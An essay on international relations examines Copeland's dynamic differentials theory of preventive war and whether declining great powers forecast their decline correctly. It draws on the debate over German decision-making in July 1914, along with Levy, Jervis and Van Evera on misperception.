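# Dynamic differentials theory and whether declining great powers judge their decline correctly

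## What it means to judge a decline correctly

States have often gone to war because their leaders expected to grow weaker than a rival and preferred to fight while they were still ahead. Political scientists call this preventive war. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), traces the motive to a fear that decline would bring less bargaining power, growing demands from a stronger rival, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. According to Levy, historians have found this reasoning behind decisions for war across nearly three thousand years. Whether strong states that fight for this reason are usually right about their decline depends a good deal on what counts as their forecast and what would make it correct.

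### Terms

Leaders start a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger rival later, even though that rival is not about to attack. They start a preemptive war because they believe an attack is imminent and want the advantage of striking first. Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), has an Israeli example of each. Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, while its later bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive because it targeted a capability that Iraq did not yet have.

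(Levy would rather speak of a preventive motive than of a preventive type of war. Most wars have several causes, and he can think of none in which the fear of decline was enough by itself.)

Dynamic differentials theory concerns relative decline, a fall in a state's power compared with its rivals. A state can decline in this sense while its economy grows. If a country with an economy of 100 grows at 2 percent a year and a neighbour with an economy of 60 grows at 5 percent, the neighbour overtakes it in the eighteenth year. By then the first country's economy is over 40 percent larger than it was at the start.

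"Power" also needs to be divided into three kinds. Military power is the force a state can use now, and economic power is what it produces. Potential power is the population, territory and resources from which it could later build both. A state can lead in one kind and trail badly in another, so "dominant state" here means the state with the greatest military power at the time, whatever its economic rank. Governments may also fear different threats from the same rival. Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about German air power.

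A window of vulnerability is a coming period in which a state expects to be weaker than its rival and open to attack or pressure. The period before it, while the state is still stronger, is its window of opportunity. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, points out in his course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), that leaders who see a window closing tend to hurry. They cut negotiations short and may leave themselves no time to warn the other side how far they will go. Believing in a window can have these effects even if the window does not exist.

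A bipolar system has two states that are much stronger than all the others, while a multipolar system has three or more great powers close enough in strength that each must consider several rivals and possible allies.

### Five judgements inside one fear

A leader who concludes "we are declining, so we must fight now" has made at least five forecasts. Levy argued in 1987 that the strength of the preventive motive depends on four expectations: how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will fall, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now with acceptable losses. His later work gives more attention to the alternatives to war, which require a fifth forecast.

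1. The trend. Is the rival gaining, and how fast? Levy suggests that leaders use speed as a stand-in for something they would much rather know, namely how far ahead the rival will finally get. A few years of fast growth can then pass for evidence about the distant future.

2. The depth. How far behind will the state end up, and for how long? British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy treats that expectation as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement. A modest shift can also matter a great deal if it carries the rival over a threshold, with nuclear weapons as the clearest case.

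3. Whether the state can stop the fall without war. It might find allies, build up its own forces, revive its economy or settle with the rival. Leaders who call their decline "inevitable" have ruled all of these out, often without much argument. Levy's working hypothesis in 1987 was that great powers hesitate to rest their long-term security on allies, because alliances tend not to last.

4. What the rival would do with its strength. Being weaker does harm only if somebody exploits it, by attacking or by threatening to. After Czechoslovakia sold arms to Egypt in 1955, Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war was bound to come. That belief, together with their failure to get arms from France or the United States, strengthened the case for striking first.

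5. Whether war now would improve matters. Winning is only part of this. The rival may rebuild within a few years, and the attacker comes out weaker too, which is worse in a multipolar system, where other great powers are near enough in strength to profit. Otto von Bismarck, who led Prussia and then Germany from 1862 to 1890, compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death.

Getting all five judgements right is harder than getting any one of them right. If a leader has an 80 percent chance of being correct on each, and the errors are independent, the chance of being correct on all five is about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

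The errors are probably not independent, though. Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observes that forecasts about the long run and about victory today may be psychologically connected even though they have no logical connection. Leaders who see only a grim future have a motive to exaggerate their chances in a war now, because otherwise they would have to admit that their problem has no solution. If Jervis is right, judgements about war are least reliable in the governments closest to starting one.

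A leader can be right about some of the five and wrong about others. Suppose that a country called Arden has the strongest army on its continent, and that its neighbour Belmar has the fastest-growing economy. Arden's chancellor studies ten years of figures for steel, railways and recruits, and correctly concludes that Belmar is catching up.

She also thinks Belmar will be twice as strong as Arden within twenty years, but Belmar's boom is nearly over and it would level off slightly stronger than Arden. She thinks only war can help, although a third country, Corrin, fears Belmar as much as she does and would sign an alliance. She is sure that Belmar will one day demand Arden's coastal provinces, but Belmar's ministers want lower tariffs and are mostly occupied with disputes over land reform. She expects to win in a single summer, but the war lasts four years, Corrin joins it against her, and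 Arden ends up weaker than Belmar's growth alone would have left it.

Steel figures may confirm that a chancellor was right about a rival's growth, but they don't show whether he was right about its intentions. Writers arguing about a real war may not notice that they are judging different forecasts when one defends a government by pointing to the rival's growth and another condemns it by pointing to the rival's peaceful intentions.

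### Two ways to score a forecast

Jervis separates two standards for judging leaders' beliefs. The first is whether their inferences were reasonable given the information available at the time. The second is whether their beliefs match what later evidence shows. The two standards require different kinds of evidence and often lead to different verdicts.

Jervis gives the example of Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office when Hitler took power. Vansittart soon concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He turned out to be right, but Jervis finds no clear sign that he had better evidence, or reasoned better, than the military officials who disagreed with him. Vansittart's own explanation was that he "knew the Germans better". A careful analysis can also turn out wrong.

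The verdict on Arden's chancellor might depend on whether she is judged by what she could have known at the time or by later evidence. If no economist anywhere saw the end of Belmar's boom coming, her forecast of the depth of Arden's decline was wrong but reasonable. If Corrin's ambassador had been hinting at an alliance for months, the chancellor fails on that point by either standard. When assigning blame, it is fair to judge leaders by what they could have known. Later evidence matters more when deciding how far to trust the next government that says it must fight before it is too late, because even reasonable forecasts are a poor guide if they usually turn out wrong.

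Neither standard is easy to apply, first because one has to find out what the leaders believed. Jervis notes that a person's views must be inferred from conflicting evidence, some of which the person produced for an audience, and that some leaders may form their beliefs after acting, to fit what they have done. Levy raises the more cynical possibility that a government may attack for quite different reasons and then use the fear of decline as an excuse. A forecast that leaders did not hold should not count for or against their judgement.

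Forecasts of war are also hard to judge because they are estimates of probability. When statesmen call a war "inevitable", Levy presumes they mean that it is very likely. If a leader puts the chance of a rival's attack at 90 percent and the attack never comes, the estimate may still have been right. Jervis says of such estimates that a single miss does not show they were wrong. One can test weather forecasters by collecting a thousand predictions of 90 percent and counting how often it rained. Major wars are far too rare for that test, and no two governments face the same odds.

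Some of the facts also remain unknown. Jervis holds that only war can settle what the true military balance was, and that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even when every relevant record is open. This makes the judgement about the rival's later conduct the hardest of the five to assess. Growth and troop numbers are better documented, but even there the measure has to capture what leaders feared. Levy warns that the usual statistical indicators of national power miss sudden changes, such as a finished railway or a new technology, and these are often what frightened leaders.

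### The future that never happened

The worst obstacle to checking a leader's forecast of decline is that war ends the peace the forecast assumed. A leader may predict that a rival will be dominant after ten more years of peace, and then start a war. The rival's economy shifts to war production or collapses, other states join the war, and the peacetime trend never runs its course. Postwar figures cannot show where that trend would have led, because the war affected them.

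Defeat is at most weak evidence that a state was wrong to fight when it did, and it does not prove that the state's forecast of decline was wrong. Jervis points out that a state may rationally fight with a small chance of winning if victory would bring large gains and defeat would be not much worse than the concessions needed to keep the peace. Leaders who start wars for this reason will often lose them without having misjudged anything.

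Winning a war does not show that a state judged its decline correctly. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 because its leaders believed Russian power in East Asia was about to jump. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its fleet in the Far East and fortifying Port Arthur. The Japanese army put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty, and the navy expected to lose half its force. Japan won, but the victory did not show whether Russia would have used its new strength against Japan once the railway was finished and the fleet enlarged. The case for war had rested on that question.

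An observer can detect one kind of error without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Two rivals cannot both be losing power relative to each other on the same measure, yet both sometimes think they are. Levy offers the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible case, with France afraid of a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. If both were judging the same kind of strength, at least one was wrong about the trend. But they may have been judging different kinds. Levy allows that one state may fear for its global position while the other fears for its regional one, in which case both can be right.

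In all other cases, the historian has to make a counterfactual claim about what would have happened. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, concedes that no one can test such claims directly, but some deserve more trust than others. The better ones change something small that could easily have gone the other way, and predict only a short distance ahead. They also rely on generalizations supported by evidence, allow for other states' reactions, and are weighed against rival accounts of what would have happened. By these rules, it is worth arguing over how large a rival's army would have been three years after the war began, but claims about who would have ruled the continent thirty years on are mostly guesswork. This is a problem because a fear of deep decline is usually a fear about the long run.

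Hindsight makes it harder to assess whether leaders judged a decline correctly. People who know how an episode ended tend to think that ending was likely all along. Readers will find the same leaders foolish if they know the state lost its war, but far-sighted if they know the rival later became a superpower.

When a state fears decline but keeps the peace, scholars can partly test its leaders' judgment by checking whether the future they feared arrived. The United States, for example, let first the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons without attacking either. Jervis complains that scholars study conflict much more than peaceful relations, so there is less research on such cases than there should be. The comparison with states that went to war is also imperfect, since a government may have kept the peace because its prospects were better to begin with.

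### The parties to the dispute

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant military powers begin major wars when they expect a deep and inevitable decline, and he treats that expectation as a response to real changes in power. Van Evera takes nearly the opposite view. He describes windows in his course notes as "common in perception, rare in reality", and in *Causes of War* (1999) he blames mistaken beliefs of this kind for many modern wars. James Fearon and Robert Powell, who build formal models of bargaining, stress the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so war may follow even when neither side has reasoned badly.

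## Copeland's case that decline is foreseen and causes major war

Dynamic differentials theory covers only major wars, which Copeland defines as wars that all the great powers in a system fight at the highest intensity and that one or more of them may not survive. Wei Zongyou's (韦宗友) Chinese review of the book, *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* (2002), counts ten conflicts that meet the definition, including the Cold War, even though the superpowers never went to war with each other. Copeland leaves out the Russo-Japanese War and the Vietnam War because he regards them as wars between two states or within one region.

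For evidence he uses thirteen cases.

| | Bipolar systems | Multipolar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | Sparta and Athens; Carthage and Rome; France and the Habsburgs | Thirty Years' War; wars of Louis XIV; Seven Years' War; Napoleonic Wars |
| After 1900 | Start of the Cold War; two Berlin crises; Cuban missile crisis | First World War; Second World War |

In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland argues that the declining side brought on all nine wars considered here, and that in the early Cold War crises, the state that foresaw its own decline began the dangerous phase. That record is remarkable if it holds, but a list of wars and near-wars cannot show how often declining powers kept the peace.

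### Who attacks and who waits

Copeland argues that the state with reason to start a major war is a strong one whose lead has peaked. Its leaders can hope to win now and expect worse odds every year. Starting a major war is so damaging and dangerous that a weak state cannot take the risk. A strong state that is still gaining on its rivals does better to wait, because whatever it wants will be easier to get in ten years. As Wei reports, Copeland concludes that any major war among rational states that seek security must be preventive.

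Copeland's argument depends heavily on the assumptions that states are rational, want security, and are unsure what their rivals will want in future. He thinks a rising state would still have reason to wait if it wanted prestige instead, since it would do better to fight once it could win quickly and with few losses.

The "dynamic differential" is the current gap in military power between the great powers and how that gap is expected to change. The size of the gap needed before a declining state attacks depends on the number of great powers.

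*German decision-making during the outbreak of World War One* (Lustermans, 2018), a bachelor's thesis that applies the theory to 1914, lists Copeland's reasons why near-equality among great powers keeps the peace in a multipolar system. If a state attacks an equal, other powers may well join the war against it, and even if it wins, it will be exhausted while neighbours that stayed out are not. Decline is also less frightening, because the other powers would probably unite against a rising state that turned aggressive, and the declining state could join them. Copeland therefore expects a major war in a multipolar system only when the declining state is clearly stronger militarily than each of the other great powers individually.

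In a bipolar system, a great power has only one opponent to beat, and no other state is strong enough to profit from the fight or rescue the loser. Copeland therefore expects a declining power to attack when the two are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker one, if its decline is steep.

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose that Arden, Belmar and Corrin each have a score for military power and (crudely) that the winner of a fight to the finish loses exactly as much strength as its opponent had.

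| | Arden | Belmar | Corrin | Arden after beating Belmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-equals | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10, beside an untouched Corrin with 90 |
| Two great powers | 100 | 90 | 5 | 10, still the strongest |
| One clear leader | 100 | 40 | 30 | 60, enough to beat Corrin too |

Suppose Belmar's score grows by 6 a year from its value in the bottom row, while the others stay the same. Arden can beat both neighbours together today, 100 against 70, but in year five their combined score reaches 100 and Arden can no longer count on winning. That deadline comes five years before Belmar alone catches up, in year ten. An observer in year four, seeing Arden lead Belmar by 100 to 64, might not understand why Arden was in a hurry.

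Belmar's ministers can make the same calculation, and they want peace because by year twenty their country will have a score of 160 and could beat Arden with 60 points to spare.

(A real war has a spread of possible results, which this scoring rule ignores. That spread is why a second-ranked state might gamble. Poor odds today are better than none later.)

### Which declines look inevitable

Copeland does not think every decline leads to war. Wei describes three forms of decline in the book. A state may stagnate, as its economy, technology and social foundations fall further behind those of other states. It may have a powerful army but a smaller economy, or less potential power, than its rival. Or it may suffer what Copeland calls a power oscillation, when a rival pulls ahead temporarily through a successful arms programme or alliance diplomacy.

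Copeland expects leaders facing an oscillation in relative power to take a harder line and perhaps provoke a crisis, but generally to stop short of war, because they can respond with an arms programme of their own. He regards decline caused by stagnation, or by a mismatch between arms and resources, as deep and inevitable, and expects either to push a dominant state towards war.

The mismatch is the less obvious of the two. Military strength depends partly on effort, so a middling country that conscripts early, trains hard and buys the best guns can outclass a much larger neighbour that has done none of this. But the smaller country has then made most of the effort it can, while its neighbour has yet to start. As the neighbour builds factories and railways, it gets more output from its people and land and uses that output to raise more divisions. The smaller country cannot match them for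 long because it has fewer people to recruit and less to tax. It could close the gap only by gaining territory and population, which other states rarely give up peacefully.

A state that leads in potential as well as military power can worry less about a decade of military decline, because it can always build more weapons. Two states with equally strong armies may therefore react very differently to the same decline.

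Germany is Copeland's main example of the mismatch. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017), a published debate on the origins of the First World War, he says that Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. But Germany may not have used up its slack. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian at UCLA, cites Niall Ferguson's estimate that Germany was spending only 3.5 percent of its national income on defence on the eve of the war.

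### Hard choices short of war

A declining state can also make concessions, take a hard line or start a crisis. Harder policies slow the decline more, but they raise the risk of a war that neither side chose. Copeland has the state weigh the risk of further decline and the risk of unintended war in a single decision, and he claims this lets him predict when it will compromise, take a hard line or attack.

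Suppose Arden's chancellor cares only about her country's survival. She puts its chances at 60 percent if she does nothing and 65 percent if she attacks now. Taking a hard line carries a 20 percent risk of slipping into war, in which case Arden's chances would also be 65 percent. If peace holds, new forts and allies will raise its long-run chances to 70 percent. The hard line therefore gives Arden a 69 percent chance of survival overall (0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 70), so she chooses it.

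If she instead thinks that forts and allies would make no difference to Belmar's rise, the 70 goes back to 60, the hard line is worth 61 percent, and attacking becomes her best option. Her choice changes only because she now believes the decline is inevitable, and she could be wrong about that. She is no more aggressive or confident of victory than before.

### The older theories

Copeland presents his theory as a repair of three older realist theories, which explain war mainly by power and the absence of any authority above states.

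Classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau expect war when one state is much stronger than the rest, and they attribute its aggression to greed, glory or a lust for power. Copeland shares their interest in unequal power but considers their theory too static. War broke out in 1914 even though two tight alliances balanced each other, and the bipolar wars between Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs were fought by near-equals.

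Kenneth Waltz and other neorealists start from anarchy and the number of great powers, and hold that a world with two great powers is safer than a world with several. Copeland accepts that states which want only security can still end up at war. But he objects that the number of great powers may stay the same for decades, so it can't explain why a system at peace one year is at war the next. Waltz would look for the cause inside states, while Copeland thinks it can be a shift in power between them.

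Copeland disagrees most sharply with hegemonic stability theory. A. F. K. Organski and Robert Gilpin hold that one dominant state keeps order, and that war comes when a rising challenger catches up in power and fights for the status that the old order denies it. Copeland asks why the challenger would not simply wait. He also cites Jacek Kugler and William Domke, who belong to the same school. They found that Germany in 1914 had almost as much actual military power as Britain, Russia and France combined, which does not look like a challenger that had only just caught up. Organski's followers can reply that the two alliances were about equal. Copeland answers that this concedes his main point about Germany, that it was stronger than any other single state.

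### Do leaders have to be right?

Copeland states his conditions in terms of what leaders expect. His central variable includes the "expected trend" in power, and he says that major war becomes more probable when decline "is seen as" deep and inevitable. Wei also reports the condition as a belief a state holds about itself. On this wording, a government that sincerely but wrongly expected to decline would behave as Copeland predicts.

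Copeland wants a systemic theory, which explains what states do by the power relations between them rather than by their leaders' personalities, their ideologies or their domestic politics. Such a theory can succeed only if leaders' beliefs follow real power fairly closely. If the same figures panicked one government and left another unmoved, the cause of the war would lie in whatever made the two governments different. Copeland therefore assumes that leaders are rational and respond to shifts in power, and so that their beliefs are roughly accurate. His evidence is mainly about what leaders believed. For example, showing that German leaders feared Russia in 1914 doesn't test whether their forecast of decline was correct.

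Copeland assumes more about some of the five judgements than others. He writes as if leaders were plainly right about the trend, saying in his contribution to the debate among Jervis and colleagues that everyone in 1914 knew Russia was growing. He is more careful about the depth and inevitability of decline, saying that it "did not seem possible" to stop Russia's long-term growth. His theory requires the declining state to have military superiority, but does not require its leaders to be confident of victory.

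Copeland's argument does not require leaders to forecast the rival's later intentions. In his account, uncertainty about a neighbour that will be much stronger is reason enough for fear. Stephen Schuker, a historian who also took part in the debate, objects that German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile, and he does not consider a war preventive if the threat was hypothetical and had no date. Copeland can answer that they did not need such intelligence, because they could not rule the threat out. But hardly any state can rule out a threat from a rising neighbour, so on this answer the case for war depends almost entirely on how deep the decline is and whether peaceful means could stop it.

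### July 1914: what each side wanted

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austrian leaders decided to punish Serbia. Germany promised Austria its support on 5 and 6 July. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilized in Serbia's defence, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

Copeland holds that Germany's civilian leaders, above all the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, preferred a general war from late June on and arranged events so that Russia would get the blame. Trachtenberg thinks they wanted a local war in which Austria crushed Serbia, and accepted the risk of a bigger one. Copeland sets out the difference by ranking five outcomes from best to worst.

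| | 1 (best) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, in Copeland's view | Continental war with allies | Local war | Negotiated peace | Status quo | Continental war without allies |
| Germany, in Trachtenberg's view (as Copeland puts it) | Local war | Negotiated peace | Status quo | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies |
| France, in Copeland's view (local war not ranked) | Status quo | Negotiated peace | Continental war with allies | Continental war without allies | |

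Copeland thinks that Russian leaders also preferred the status quo to any general war, because their army and railways would be stronger by 1917. If war could not be avoided, they would rather fight beside France than let Germany defeat the two countries one at a time.

Copeland and Trachtenberg rank Germany's preferences in the same order, except for where they place continental war with allies. In game theory terms, Copeland gives Germany "deadlock" preferences, which means it would rather fight than accept any settlement on offer. Trachtenberg's Germany is playing "chicken", where it would prefer a settlement to war but refuses to back down in the hope that the other side will. An outside observer may not be able to tell which game Germany is playing until very late in a crisis.

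### The restraint of Austria in 1912 and 1913

Copeland relies heavily on a change in German policy. During the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, Austria came close to attacking Serbia more than once, and Austrian and Russian troops stood ready on their common border for months. Germany held Austria back. On 10 February 1913 Bethmann wrote to the Austrian foreign minister that Russia could hardly stand by if Austria attacked Serbia. He added that it would be an "error of incalculable magnitude" to force a solution now, when more favourable conditions might lie ahead. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told his Austrian counterpart that a European war was bound to come sooner or later, but that the Slavs must be the aggressors.

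Copeland argues that Germany held back earlier because it was still enlarging its army and widening the Kiel Canal for its battleships. In his account, it was ready by July 1914, so it pushed Austria toward war.

Copeland also cites a meeting of 8 December 1912, the so-called War Council. In Lustermans's summary of his account, nobody there challenged Moltke's view that Germany had to fight a preventive war, and Admiral Tirpitz asked for another year and a half to prepare the navy. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Christopher Clark says in *The Sleepwalkers* that Bethmann was not even invited and afterwards worked against the meeting's decisions. Trachtenberg reports that almost all historians have given up the claim that the council decided on war. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who made that claim famous, later denied ever having meant it.

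One episode from 1913 also complicates the contrast with July 1914. Germany supported Austria when it threatened Montenegro over the town of Scutari, according to Copeland because German leaders expected Russia to stay out. On that explanation, Germany's policy in 1913 was to back Austria when Russia seemed unlikely to fight. If German leaders also expected Russia to stay out in early July 1914, they were following the same policy, and there was no reversal that had to be explained by a plan for war.

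There is evidence that German leaders in July 1914 thought Russia might stay out. Trachtenberg cites a diary record of their meeting on 5 July, which reports a general view that the Russians would not join in if Austria moved quickly. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, still hoped to keep the war local. Copeland can point to Bethmann's warning of February 1913 that Russia could hardly stand aside. But Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria when he wrote that, as Trachtenberg observes, and so had a reason to stress the danger.

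### The Riezler diary

Copeland uses the diary of Kurt Riezler, the chancellor's private secretary and confidant, to show what Bethmann really expected. According to *The First World War*, a history of the last years of the Habsburg monarchy, German historians have long regarded the diary as a key source for the thinking in Bethmann's circle.

In a diary entry that Copeland dates to 6 July, Riezler records Chancellor Bethmann's alarm at Russia's growing army and its planned railways into Poland. Riezler also writes that Austria is getting weaker and that action against Serbia "can lead to a world war", which Bethmann expects to overturn everything that exists, whoever wins. "The future belongs to Russia, which grows and grows," he writes. Copeland infers that Bethmann knew how likely a general war was and saw Russian growth as the reason for it. He also infers that Bethmann did not want war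 as a cure for unrest at home, because he expected it to bring revolution closer. Trachtenberg agrees on this last point, and both reject Fischer's older argument that German elites went to war to save their position at home.

The entry is strong evidence of fear but less clear evidence of a plan, because a man who says that a step "can" lead to world war may be describing a risk he dreads.

Much therefore depends on the entry of 8 July. Bethmann tells Riezler that if war comes from the east, so that Germany fights for Austria and not Austria for Germany, there is a prospect of winning. If war does not come, because the tsar does not want it or France counsels peace, Germany "still" (*doch noch*) has the prospect of splitting the Entente, the grouping of France, Russia and Britain. Copeland takes "still" to mark the second outcome as a consolation prize. This is a natural reading, but people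 also talk this way about a gamble when they think they can live with either result, and one adverb is thin evidence that Bethmann ranked a continental war above a diplomatic triumph.

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether Riezler reworked his diary pages for July 1914, which survive on loose sheets. Sösemann (2014), in *Die 'Juli-Krise' im Riezler-Tagebuch*, published a separate critical edition of the entries for these weeks. It begins on 7 July, a day after the date Copeland gives.

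Konrad Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969) uses the same chancellor's words for a different conclusion, presenting Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk. It quotes Bethmann's admission to a visitor in February 1918 that "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." Bethmann mentioned the constant threat of attack and the generals' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. He added that only an understanding with England could have prevented the war. By 1918 he had reasons to share the blame with the generals, so his words are better evidence that preventive thinking was present than that it was decisive.

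### The declaration of war on 1 August

Copeland's best evidence comes from the end of the crisis. On 31 July the German government learned that Russia had ordered general mobilization. It gave Russia twelve hours to back down or face German mobilization, without mentioning that it was already preparing a declaration of war. It declared war on Russia the next day, although German forces would not be ready to attack Russia for weeks. It had not yet declared war on France, which it meant to attack first.

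Germany had no military reason to hurry, and Moltke was the only senior officer who knew of the plan. Copeland concludes that Bethmann wanted to prevent a last-minute deal between Austria and Russia. Bethmann told his angry generals that international law required a declaration before an attack. Copeland calls this explanation absurd because the government was about to invade neutral Belgium.

Two remarks support Copeland's case. On 31 July, a German Foreign Office official let slip that his government's only fear was that Russia would back down and accept the ultimatum. The British ambassador in St Petersburg heard this through a neutral diplomat, and Copeland takes it from the ambassador's memoirs, so the evidence is indirect. The second remark has a better source, the diary of Admiral Müller, who was present when it was made on 1 August. The Kaiser had heard that Britain might keep France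 neutral and wanted to halt the advance in the west. Moltke protested that this would wreck the army's deployment, then said, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well," and Müller recorded no objection from anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with a government that still hoped the other side would back down. It fits Copeland's ranking well for the last two days of the crisis. It is much weaker evidence about early July, since leaders who had wanted only a local war might have changed their minds once Russia mobilized and they thought the larger war was coming anyway. Moltke had also been pressing for war for some time, so his impatience is weak evidence of what Bethmann wanted.

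Moltke's views also pose a problem for another part of the theory, which holds that a declining state in a multipolar system should attack only if it is clearly stronger than each rival. Trachtenberg notes that when Moltke's Austrian counterpart asked him in May 1914 what he would do if the campaign in the west failed, he replied, "We do not have superiority over the French." He may have meant only the forces he could spare for that front. Trachtenberg also notes that Moltke expected a long and exhausting struggle and thought Germany still "more or less a match" for its enemies. Copeland accepts that the generals were not confident. His argument can still hold if "clearly superior" means stronger than any one opponent, rather than sure of beating all of them.

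### Did the others think the same way?

Trachtenberg grants that preventive thinking influenced German policy. He objects that this would not make Germany chiefly responsible if its rivals were thinking the same way, and he finds plenty of such thinking in France. General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, was reported in early 1913 to favour "a war now as being a good opportunity". Raymond Poincaré, later president, told the Russian ambassador in October 1912 that France might have to initiate a war under certain circumstances and that the Entente would win. On 30 July 1914 the Russian military attaché in Paris saw "unconcealed joy" among the French general staff.

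The French had a political reason to prefer a war that began in the Balkans. Russia would certainly fight in such a war, but might not fight over a quarrel between France and Germany alone.

Copeland replies that a state thinks preventively when it could have peace but chooses war because peace would mean decline. A state that expects war whatever it does, and would rather fight now with its allies than later without them, is only choosing when to fight. He says Germany had put France in that second position by late July 1914. French policy in 1913 and 1914 was to lend Russia money for railways, lengthen military service at home and gain time. During the crisis the French government pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted war.

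In Copeland's account, only the Germans believed that their position would worsen with time, so France and Germany were not each claiming to lose ground to the other.

Copeland's claim that the evidence of French eagerness comes mostly from late July is less convincing, because Castelnau's and Poincaré's remarks date from 1912 and 1913, when no general war was under way. Copeland concedes in a note that French diplomatic language in 1912 sometimes suggested a wish for Russia to bring on a war, but he then relies on what France did over the next two years. Schuker offers the simpler defence that preventive thinking in France and Russia was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. That defence is also incomplete, because Poincaré was a civilian, though his words in 1912 fall some way short of a decision for war in 1914.

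### Why Russia did not wait

Russia raises a different problem for the theory. If rising states want to delay war, Russian leaders should have given way in July 1914, let Serbia be punished, and finished building up their army. In *Shifting power, preventive logic, and the response of the target*, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Jack Levy and the historian William Mulligan ask why Russia, as the target of a preventive war, did not choose to buy time.

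Russia seems to have tried to avoid war at one stage. Trachtenberg mentions that Poincaré was upset to learn of a Russian decision to tell Serbia to let the Austrians march in unopposed and rely on the great powers to settle its future. Copeland argues that Russia lost this option once its leaders saw that Germany wanted war, because concessions would then have gained them nothing. In his account, the short ultimatum and quick declaration of war also gave them little chance to reconsider.

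Clark's account, which Lustermans sets against Copeland's, gives Russian leaders more reasons of their own. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, had said repeatedly that Russia would act if Austria attacked Serbia. By 28 July the French ambassador had assured him of French support. Russian leaders also feared, for reasons unrelated to Germany, that their position would worsen with time. The Ottoman Empire had ordered two modern battleships from Britain, and Russian admirals dreaded their arrival in the Black Sea. Russian leaders thought that losing Serbia would make it harder to ever control the straits leading out of that sea.

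Delay may therefore harm a rising state. To secure three years of peace, Russia might have had to abandon a client, break public promises and give France reason to doubt the alliance, and each of these would have reduced the strength it was waiting to acquire. Russia was gaining on Germany but feared for its position in the Black Sea. Copeland's prediction that rising states want to wait can be right about their general preference and still fail in a particular crisis, when waiting would require damaging concessions.

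### Decline that depends on trade

In two later books, *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) and *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland widened the theory and renamed it dynamic realism. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, a review of both, says the main addition is expectations about trade. Great powers depend on foreign markets, raw materials and trade routes. If their leaders expect access to continue, they have reason to keep the peace. If they expect to lose access, they foresee decline and turn to harder policies, which often lead to war.

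Copeland codes economic interdependence as having played a moderate to strong causal role in thirty of the forty case periods in his 2015 book. He argues that pessimistic expectations about trade sharpened German fears of encirclement before both world wars, and that Japan tried to make peace with the United States until the American embargo of 1941. In his 2024 book, he extends the argument to American foreign policy since the Revolution, treating access to commerce as a main motive for wars that Americans usually explain in terms of liberty or democracy.

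Dynamic realism also gives more weight to the risk of unwanted escalation. A state may need to expand its economic sphere as insurance against future threats, but expansion may alarm the states whose markets it needs and lead them to cut it off.

Once the theory includes trade, leaders also have to judge a rival's intentions. In Copeland's 2000 book, a rival's size and growth were enough to make them fear it, but whether trade continues depends on what other governments decide. Decline is also less inevitable, because a government that could cut off trade can promise not to.

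Copeland's advice on China shows the difference between his earlier and later work. Wei reports that in 2000 Copeland expected a rising China to stay peaceful and recommended engagement for as long as the United States led in every kind of power. Any later turn to containment would depend less on Chinese goodwill than on how deep and irreversible American leaders judged their country's decline to be. In his later work he also worries about Chinese expectations. He wants the United States to deter expansion in East Asia while assuring China that trade will continue if it avoids aggression, and he warns that all-out economic containment could push China towards war over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That assurance will calm Chinese leaders only if they believe future American governments will honour it.

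## The case that leaders misjudge their decline

Copeland mostly assumes that leaders' beliefs follow real power. Scholars who have compared beliefs with real power tend to doubt this, though they disagree about how leaders misjudge it. Van Evera thinks leaders tend to be too alarmed and see dangerous windows that don't exist. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, studied a government that noticed its decline late and unevenly, with some departments too pessimistic and others too optimistic.

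If Van Evera is right, outsiders should discount almost any government's claim that it is running out of time. But if the government Friedberg studied was typical, no general discount will work, because the errors are not all in the same direction.

### How real windows cause war

In *Causes of War*, Van Evera agrees with Copeland that a declining state has reason to fight early and a rising one to wait. The rising state should therefore offer whatever would keep the peace. He argues that this often fails because windows also hinder diplomacy.

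One obstacle is the commitment problem. In the 1930s, Arab leaders in Palestine doubted any settlement with the Zionists because they expected the Zionists to break it once the Jewish population had grown. David Ben-Gurion, who took part in the talks for the Zionists, later agreed with their reasoning.

Rising states also have a motive to hide what they want. Baron Hayashi advised in 1895 that Japan should keep "perfectly quiet", build up its strength and wait for its opportunity. Hiding a grievance may postpone an attack, but it also prevents other governments from settling the grievance.

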